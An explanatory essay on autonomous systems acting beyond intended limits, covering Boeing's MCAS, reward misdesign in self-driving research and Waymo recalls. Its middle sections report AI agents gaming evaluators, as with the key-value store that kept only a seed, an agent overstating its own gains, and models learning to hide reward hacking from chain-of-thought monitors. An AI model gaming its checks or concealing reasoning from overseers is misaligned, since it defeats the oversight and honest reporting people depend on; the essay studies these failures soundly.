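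Sources give different ratings for a false activation. SCSC reports that Boeing rated MCAS failures as "major", because of the 0.6-degree limit, while internal sheets that the House committee obtained use the next rating up, "hazardous". Both can be right, since the rating in the sheets came from tight turns that airliners seldom make. For the hazardous case Boeing had to show a probability of no more than $10^{-7}$. It took credit for the aircraft's being in that part of its flight range only one time in a thousand:

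$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}.$$

The system could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the target allowed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the $10^{-3}$ figure is meant for choosing test flights and that using it this way isn't standard. Multiplying by it is reasonable only if the failure is much less dangerous in the rest of the flight range, but both crashes followed ordinary take-offs.

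### What the regulator knew

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators "on numerous occasions" of MCAS's expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version work during certification flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But it found that nobody had updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version, and that the documents Boeing submitted would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. These accounts are compatible, because someone can watch software work at low speed without learning that it depends on one sensor.

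The description of MCAS was also spread across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and Boeing discussed it with separate groups at the FAA. The review team thought that if engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special paper on this new use of the stabilizer. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers on the aircraft, none about MCAS.

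Some of the vagueness was deliberate. According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The notes include a proposal to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The House committee concedes that this description was technically accurate. Boeing replied that it never hid MCAS and had expressly called it new in its communications. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the redesign, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing take MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

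### Delegated approval

The FAA lets qualified company employees make some certification findings on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of the safety analyses most relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the stabilizer analysis and delegated its approval. The following month it rejected the flight computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

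About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers. Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review held that its extent doesn't in itself make certification unsafe if the regulator stays involved. The review team believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, which is plausible but impossible to test. If the FAA had kept the approvals itself, that alone would not have been enough, because its engineers would still have received an assessment based on the older software.

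### The four-second pilot

Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow about one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting. Manufacturers had come to use those four seconds to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure. Boeing reasoned that MCAS, at 0.27 degrees per second, would move the stabilizer only a little over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot could easily handle.

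| At 0.27 degrees per second | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish one activation | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, MCAS would have finished moving the stabilizer before the pilot was expected to respond, so a slow response made no difference to the first activation. Under the new limit, the result depended on how quickly the pilot responded. Boeing also had to show that the aircraft was controllable when out of trim, and it did so with the stabilizer 0.6 degrees off. That figure came from three seconds of ordinary trim at 0.2 degrees per second, not from the original MCAS limit. Under the new limit, a single MCAS activation at low speed could move the stabilizer by four times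 that amount.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabilizer and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

Pilots facing a false activation in service would also have had more to deal with than those in the simulator. The false reading that started MCAS could also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produce wrong airspeed and altitude displays. The NTSB found that Boeing hadn't tested these effects together. It also found that pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed on either of the two accident flights, or on an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS activated and the crew landed safely. AIN's *Test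 Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) adds that FAA guidance permitted assumptions about pilot responses without clear direction on what they should take into account.

Pilots could stop MCAS with switches that cut power to the trim motor. But if they did so before trimming back, they had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft's speed and the stabilizer's tilt increase.

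### Which part was excess autonomy?

Boeing's engineers deliberately gave MCAS 2.5 degrees of trim authority at low speed, and their managers approved it. The safety assessment covered only the high-speed version, so the low-speed authority was outside the documented scope.

Boeing did not intend MCAS to activate repeatedly on a false reading. Its own requirements, written before the crashes, specified that MCAS must "not interfere with dive recovery" and must not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". MCAS did both on the accident flights. The House committee also found that the chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The unlimited total movement from repeated activations was therefore excess autonomy, no matter whose intentions count. Whether the 2.5 degrees allowed per activation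 was also excess depends on whether the FAA's intentions count, since its engineers apparently never knowingly agreed to that figure.

Both crashes involved a malfunctioning sensor. Working sensors would have prevented them, but MCAS would still have had the same authority the next time a sensor failed.

### The redesign as a set of limits

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. Its final review, published in November 2020, listed seven safety items. For each item, the right-hand column of the table gives a question an auditor could have asked before certification.

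| What the FAA found | What changed | Question that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could start MCAS | The software uses both sensors and guards against a false reading from either | Which single wrong signal can start this function? |
| Using the trim switch reset MCAS, so it acted again | One activation per high angle-of-attack event | How many times can it act if the signal stays wrong? |
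| Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator control | What is the largest total movement, and can the pilot overcome it? |
| Crews couldn't manage the stabilizer and the other effects of the sensor failure | The changes above, eight new or revised procedures, and more training | What happens if the pilot takes ten seconds? |
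| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft | Does each delivered aircraft have the warnings in the design? |
| A rare flight computer fault could also drive the stabilizer | A monitor across the two computers shuts down wrong commands | What else can move the same surface? |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor | An independent check after repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft before its return to service | Would the repair test notice a sensor that is always wrong by the same amount? |

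The first three changes reduce the granted scope directly, and the third is the most useful model for other systems. The new limit protects the pilot's ability to control the aircraft however many commands MCAS gives, whereas a lower limit on each movement would still have let several small movements add up. The new limit can't be a single number of degrees, because the elevator control a pilot needs varies with the flying conditions.

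The sixth item had played no part in either crash. Boeing and the FAA found it when they reviewed MCAS in one integrated safety analysis, which is good evidence that the original, fragmented analyses had missed other problems. This time the FAA delegated none of the approvals for the MCAS changes, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the work. The Technical Advisory Board (2022), an independent panel that the FAA set up to check the redesign, accepted the final integrated assessment. The board also made Boeing explain an error about a trim monitor in one fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine.

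### What hindsight may exaggerate

All seven questions are easy to write in hindsight, but in 2016 an auditor would have had thousands of others to ask about the whole airliner. An auditor who checked the paperwork against the rules might have found nothing wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards the modified aircraft had to meet. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the regulations.

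The most damaging emails also look clearer in the House committee's report than they could have at the time, because its staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and knew what they were looking for. Nobody has counted how many equally worried emails concerned parts that never failed. The 2012 simulator result came from one pilot in a tight turn, and another pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with the same runaway in about four seconds. Satcom Guru points out that the assumption that pilots would stop a runaway stabilizer had served the industry well for decades.

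Boeing's own staff asked two of these questions at the time. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against the trim switch, a colleague wrote that a pilot might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" but didn't think it was a safety issue. Participants in a meeting that month decided against a redesign. Another engineer, asked about faulty readings, had said that MCAS would shut down immediately. That was wrong, and a simulator test with one steady false reading would have shown it.

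## How does a system get more freedom to learn than intended?

Boeing's engineers had to change values in a table to give MCAS more authority. Training can expand what a learning system does without anyone editing a limit, so a reviewer has to check both what the training could change and what the finished system can do.

### Five questions about learning

A designer can describe a system's learning freedom by answering five questions:

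- Which parts of the system can change?
- What data can it learn from?
- What signal does the learning try to improve?
- When can it change?
- Who accepts the result?

The spam filter that retrains every night can change the weights it gives to words, and its signal is agreement with users' flags. Suppose a script installs each new version if it does at least as well as the old one on last week's messages. An advertising firm could open a few hundred accounts and flag a rival's newsletter until the filter blocked it. The designers meant the filter to learn from its users' honest opinions, but it learns from anyone with an account. The script wouldn't catch the problem, because last week's messages carry the same false flags.

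The answers depend heavily on whether learning continues after release. The table compares three ways a carmaker could build the same lane-keeping system.

| | Frozen before release | Retrained in batches from fleet data | Updates while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | No parameters after release | Any parameter, between versions | Whatever parameters the designers left open, in each car |
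| Data | A set that the developers chose | Recordings from customers' cars | Whatever that car meets on the road |
| Signal | Acts only before release | Developers can revise it for each version | Acts with nobody watching |
| When | Never after release | Every few weeks or months | At any moment |
| Who accepts the result | The release team, once | The release team, for each version | Nobody, unless the software contains its own checks |

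If each car adjusts itself, 100,000 cars soon become 100,000 slightly different systems, and engineers can't assume that a test of one covers the rest. If the company instead retrains one model in batches and sends each version to every car, engineers can test a version before any customer gets it, and a regulator may require fresh approval for some updates. Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* describes a Tesla announced in late 2016 as a car that was learning to drive, because its makers continually updated its algorithms with new data. Descriptions like this don't make clear which of the two methods is used.

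Freezing a model prevents later changes to its parameters but doesn't undo the effects of earlier training. Most of the evidence on excess freedom to learn concerns training before release.

### Signals that reward more than designers meant

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by giving it points for what it does and adjusting it to earn more. The rule that awards the points is the *reward function*. The system may learn to do anything that earns points, whether or not the designers intended it.

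Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed reward functions from 19 publications. They compared the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crashing car higher.

This can happen when a designer rewards progress and sets the crash penalty too low. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it scores $50 - 20 = 30$, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 1,000 fixes that comparison but leaves another problem. A car that crashes every 150 kilometres earns 1,500 points between crashes and loses 1,000, so it still beats the parked car. With $r$ points per kilometre and a penalty of $C$, driving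 scores better than staying parked whenever the car averages more than

$$\frac{C}{r}$$

kilometres per crash, which here is only 100.

Knox and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety isn't a fair standard.

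One argument for lenient penalties is that a car that is just beginning to learn may learn never to move if every crash brings a large penalty. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can instead start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A car trained this way may stay in its lane when it should move over for a pedestrian.

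One test for a loophole in the reward function starts with a record of something unwanted that a trained system did. The designer calculates the reward for that record, changes the record as little as possible to remove the unwanted behavior, and calculates the reward again. If the original version scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to its destination, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 50 points on arrival. A direct trip of 100 metres scores 150. The trained car instead circles a roundabout ten times on the way, and each lap takes it 20 metres closer and 20 metres further away. The laps add 200 points, for a total of 350. The minimally corrected trip is the same drive without the laps. It scores only 150, so the reward has a loophole according to the test.

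The designers can close it by deducting a point for each metre the car moves away. If $d_t$ is the distance left at step $t$, the points for progress then add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T,$$

which depends only on where the car starts and finishes. Both trips now score 150. The car no longer gains by circling, although it doesn't lose anything either, so the designers might also charge for time.

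If the test shows that the corrected trip scores higher and the car circles anyway, the training has failed to find the better behaviour and the reward function is not at fault. But somebody has to notice the circling before they can run the test. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because researchers had tuned the rewards by trial and error, as all eight teams that described their process had done. Such tuning removes the loopholes that show up in the test setting and may leave others. The review covers research publications up to about 2021, so its proportions don't apply to the cars that companies operate now, although the arithmetic applies to any system that trades progress against accidents.

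*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, in which AI agents wrote key-value stores, databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. An evaluator scored each program for speed and correctness, and the agents used the results to write the next version. After about a dozen versions without progress, the reported speed in one run rose sixfold. The test values could be calculated from the key and a small seed, so the agent had written a program that kept only the seed and recalculated each value on request. It returned the correct values without storing them.

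In this experiment, the programs changed while the agents' own parameters stayed fixed, and the evaluator acted as a reward function. Liu and colleagues recommend putting unpredictable content in the test values, and they added an auditing agent that looks for tricks and writes new tests. With the auditing agent in place, the programs passed all the tests and beat the best existing database on all 18 specifications, so the freedom to search widely produced real improvements as well as tricks.

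Some tricks are acceptable if the designers want them. Another program placed each item directly by its numerical key, which was fast but worked only because the keys in that test were closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the real keys will also be closely packed whole numbers, the designers should write this into the specification, which makes the trick a legitimate specialisation.

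What a model learns from a reward signal may affect how it behaves on other tasks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning mainly made a model more sensitive to what it believed the grader preferred. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach it different beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honest admissions of failure or covert rule-breaking that completed the task. The model's honesty in tests depended on which belief it had. A fault in the reward could therefore do damage outside the tasks where it occurs, if the model takes the fault as evidence of what graders want.

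### Learning to change the inputs

A news app that predicts which articles its readers will click can become more accurate by making better predictions or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the training method wouldn't learn to exploit it, even with plenty of time and capacity. Designers can rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists.

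They built a very simple test for this. At each step, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its score is the squared error. The best honest guess is 0 for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the expected error per step is

$$1 + 1 = 2$$

for honest guesses, and about

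$$(1 + 0.5^2) + 0 = 1.25$$

for a program that always guesses 0 for the second number and just over 0.5 for the first. The trick makes the current guess worse and the next one better.

Programs trained the ordinary way passed the test, because ordinary training adjusts the program to reduce the current error, and within a single step a guess above 0.5 only adds to that error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, which trained many copies of the program at once. At regular intervals, the loop replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and varied settings such as the learning rate. A program that happened to guess above 0.5 scored well, so the loop copied it. With large populations, the programs often failed the test, although the task and the score were the same. Shorter intervals also led to more failures.

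In a second test, a program chose each round whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. The researchers set the training method to count only the current round, so the program should never have cooperated. With an outer loop, it often did. Even without an outer loop, a standard method called Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The program seldom changed its choice, so it was usually cooperating again when the extra point arrived, and Q-learning credited the point to that choice instead of the previous one. Training a system on only the current round's reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to ignore future rewards.

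The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each copy through a series of separate environments. When a copy improves its environment, the next copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select the copy that made the improvement. With context swapping, both tests gave nearly the same results as ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation could still reach 20%.

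It didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic and readers used the app more if they liked the top article. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed more and the mix of readers changed faster. Among programs of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

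Krueger and colleagues built the changes in readers into their simulation, so it can't measure how much a real app changes its readers. The result most applicable to real systems is that adding a selection step can change what a system learns even when the official goal stays the same. A company that tries several versions of an app and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing a similar kind of selection by hand. Even if each version comes from harmless training, the company needs to examine how it chooses between them.

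An AI agent can now run the outer loop. In *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) let an agent work on the data, reward and training method for a speech model. When progress stalled, they told it only that some recordings were still bad. The agent surveyed the literature, switched to training a different part of the model and wrote a new reward. The share of bad recordings fell from 13.4% to 6.1%, as judged by separate measures that the agent couldn't train on.

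The agent's own reward was less reliable. For Chinese speech, it overstated the gain in naturalness by 43–56% compared with the separate measure. Chen and colleagues' rules for accepting or rejecting each new model covered only the part the agent had started with, so no model from the second part went through them. The test set also leaked into the agent's instructions, because the rules checked the models and not the prompts. The leak affected three late candidates, none of which went into the final model. This was one project with a small speech model, so the percentages won't transfer. The gap in the rules could easily recur elsewhere, because any agent that can redefine the problem can move outside rules written for the original one.

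### Signals that reach the wrong part

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text the *chain of thought*, or CoT, and search it for signs of cheating. But if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that gave a model more freedom to learn than intended. A penalty for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks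 that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 by the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought hacking had more than halved.

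In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. The same parameters could change in both runs. The unintended freedom came from what the training signal could reach, so a reviewer who checked only which parameters were trainable would have missed it.

Google's run was small and wasn't part of any production model, but similar mistakes have affected released ones. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the written reasoning during some training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. OpenAI found the mistake with a new automated scan. It saw no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

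Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts that conclusion but describes how a rare effect could have escaped notice. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those attempts and got a lower score each time. That would be

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

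or 15 attempts in a million. (The review makes it ten times as many, which is a slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while OpenAI's general measure of its reasoning stayed the same. The review gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of something this concerning. It also notes that companies train on such a large scale that even a tiny share of one run may exceed the whole of a typical research experiment.

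Anthropic made the mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic could have found the error by reading exactly what the reward function received in a random sample of episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%.

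A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. A reviewer who sampled 100 episodes would miss an error that rare about 99% of the time, and would need to sample roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one that affected exactly 0.01%. Redwood Research suggests an automated check in which the developer rewrites only the reasoning and sees whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward depends on the reasoning when it shouldn't.

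An older Anthropic model, Opus 4, is harder to classify. Its training signal also reached its reasoning, apparently because the company hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. If nobody had decided whether the signal was allowed to reach the reasoning, it's unclear whether the exposure was unintended.

### When a system shapes its next training data

A system in use affects the world, and developers often collect the next training set from the world it has affected. The system can then learn about the consequences of its own decisions when its designers meant it to learn about something else.

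Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model, described by Caruana and others in 2015, that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to give them less care, it would have removed the reason for the low prediction.

Retraining wouldn't necessarily fix this. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die with intensive care and 15% with ordinary care, and a hospital gives intensive care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. The first model is trained on records from when doctors gave all these patients intensive care, so it predicts 5% and the hospital switches them to ordinary care. The next year 15% die. A model retrained on that year's records predicts 15%, so the hospital returns these patients to intensive care, and the next retrained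 model predicts 5% again. The hospital changes its policy every year, although each model is accurate on its own training data.

If the hospital instead retrains often on all its records, the predicted risk settles near 8%. About 70% of these patients then get intensive care, since $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 15 = 8$, and more of the group die than under the doctors' original policy. A frozen model would lead to even more deaths, because it would keep them all in ordinary care.

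Krueger and colleagues mention a proposal by Schulam and Saria to predict how each patient would fare under different treatments. This is the right thing to predict, but the developers couldn't do it for asthmatic patients using the hospital's first records, because none of those patients received ordinary care. The developers would need other evidence, such as a trial or medical knowledge of the disease.

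The same thing can happen on the road when a system works well. A collision alert that makes drivers brake in time leaves fewer crashes in the records. If developers trained a later model on those records without including the alerts, following another car closely would look safer than it is. Both examples show how a loop would work, but they aren't evidence of how often one has caused harm in hospitals or cars.

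According to the forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update in 2025. The post is hostile to OpenAI, but the withdrawal isn't in dispute. OpenAI presumably meant the ratings to measure how useful the answers were, but users could also reward answers that pleased them. The case shows that users' reactions can change a deployed model, but it doesn't show the rest of the loop, in which the model changes its users and their new reactions train the next version.

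A model's outputs can also become training data directly. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from earlier ones, so a new model could inherit a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning. Even if the new model's developers keep every grader away from its reasoning, they could still pass on the effects of exposing the older model's reasoning to graders. They would discover this only by checking how the older model was trained.

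## Why do self-driving cars act outside the limits set for them?

A driverless car stays within its operational design domain only if something detects that it is about to leave. This is easy for a limit drawn on a map, because the route planner can exclude any street outside the area. Limits that depend on conditions are much harder to detect, such as a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. The car's sensors have to detect the cones, its software has to interpret them correctly, and the rule against entering has to outweigh every rule that favours driving on. Cars with a human supervisor have a different problem, because their makers often rely on the supervisor to enforce the limit.

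### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel and opened California's freeways to paying passengers in November 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes cars driving into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

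Waymo restricted freeway driving again and filed a recall in June. A robotaxi recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, usually fixed by a software update that the company may have installed before filing. Waymo's new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. All its driverless cars had the software by 29 June.

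The cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic on another freeway.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from all California freeways, effective 11 November, calling its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson told reporters that incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and that the new incidents came after those measures. The ban covers passenger trips and driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with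 a specialist in the car, and it plans to, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway trips in its other cities and filed two more recalls on 19 November.

Press reports have mixed up the sizes of these recalls. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, cites a report that puts the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. That figure matches the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each November recall, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet.

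| Waymo recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (25E084) | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove past them | New software on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but didn't stop | Interim limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development at filing |
| June 2026 (26E035) | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones, with 13 entries listed | New software on all cars by 29 June |
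| November 2026 (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes, with 11 entries listed | No final remedy by 30 November; cars kept off freeways |
| November 2026 (manual traffic control) | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Update completed on 6 November, before the filing |

Of the 24 entries in the two freeway filings, 15 happened on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. The number of entries also grows with the fleet. A fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week and handles 99.5% of them correctly enters five closed lanes a week, and a fleet twice the size enters ten.

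In its filing, Waymo gives two causes for the spring entries, joined by "and/or", and the classification depends on which one applied. If a car failed to recognise the construction zone, it malfunctioned, because it would have stayed out if its recognition had worked. But if it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, it may not have malfunctioned. In that case, the software allowed the car to enter a closed lane when nobody meant it to, which is excess autonomy.

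The DMV's conditions suggest another reading. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain". On this reading, construction zones are inside the domain. The state knowingly allowed the cars onto roads where they would meet such zones, and the cars drove badly there. The mistake would then be that the state deliberately gave the cars more permission than their abilities justified.

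Earlier testing did not prevent this. Waymo told Paoletto that its cars had been driving on California's freeways for years before it offered rides there. If a specialist sat in the car and took over at the cones, those miles would make the software look better than it was, just as the pharmacy's record of orders did while a pharmacist was still checking them.

### Limits that don't rely on the car's eyesight

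A company can also keep its cars away from places where the hazard is likely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation" the same day, using its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

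This directly reduces the scope granted to the cars, and it works even if their software never learns to judge the depth of water. However, it also keeps cars off many roads that turn out to be dry. A weather forecast can't predict when a police officer will start holding back traffic, so the equivalent measure for freeways is to keep the cars off them altogether, as Waymo did in November.

The flood case is hard to classify because Waymo's filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The car detected the hazard, so perception alone can't account for what happened. If engineers chose slowing for all standing water because most puddles are shallow, they deliberately let the car drive on but defined the situations too broadly. If nobody considered deep water on a fast road, the car was free to drive on because of an unintended gap in the specification.

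### Why cars drove past school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. In one incident that NHTSA investigated, a car steered around the front of a bus, passed close to students getting off and then drove down the bus's left side.

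Waymo's cars follow a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The rule had been harmless for some time, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

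Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone touching the rule. Suppose waiting costs 10 points multiplied by the probability $p$ that the car is blocking the bus, and driving past costs a fixed 4 points. The software chooses whichever costs less. If the old predictions put $p$ at 0.2, waiting costs 2 points and the car stays. If the new ones put it at 0.5, waiting costs 5 points and the car goes. In general, with a cost $B$ for blocking and $M$ for moving, the car moves whenever

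$$p > \frac{M}{B}.$$

Raising $M$ makes the mistake rarer. The designers can prevent it entirely, at least when the car has recognised the stop arm, only with a rule that forbids moving whatever the value of $p$. Waymo's remedy seems closer to such a rule, since the company wrote that its cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus.

This is the clearest example of excess autonomy among Waymo's recalls. The freedom to leave a stopped school bus was already in the cars' granted scope before August, and the new predictions brought it into their exercised scope. The cars also malfunctioned, because the predictions were wrong. But better predictions alone would still have left the cars free to leave a stopped school bus the next time a prediction was wrong.

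Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all the cars had new software by 17 November. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

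On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record reports that the agency found most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025.

That finding is weaker than it may seem, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the period before it. Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the remedy date, and the query opened about 51 weeks after that date. If the cars had passed buses at a constant rate throughout, roughly 85% of the incidents would have come after the remedy, or slightly less given the summer holidays. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the remedy even if the rate had fallen sharply. But a recall remedy is meant to remove the defect, and cars were still passing buses.

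Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). This is some evidence of improvement, although a car can pass a bus without being cited, as the first known case shows. Wilson also writes that the Austin school district reported 19 violations after the update. *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (Insurance Journal, 2025) gives at least 19 as the Texas total since the start of the school year, which would include violations from before the update. The Insurance Journal report is probably right, since it dates from the week of the recall.

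### When a person gives the wrong answer

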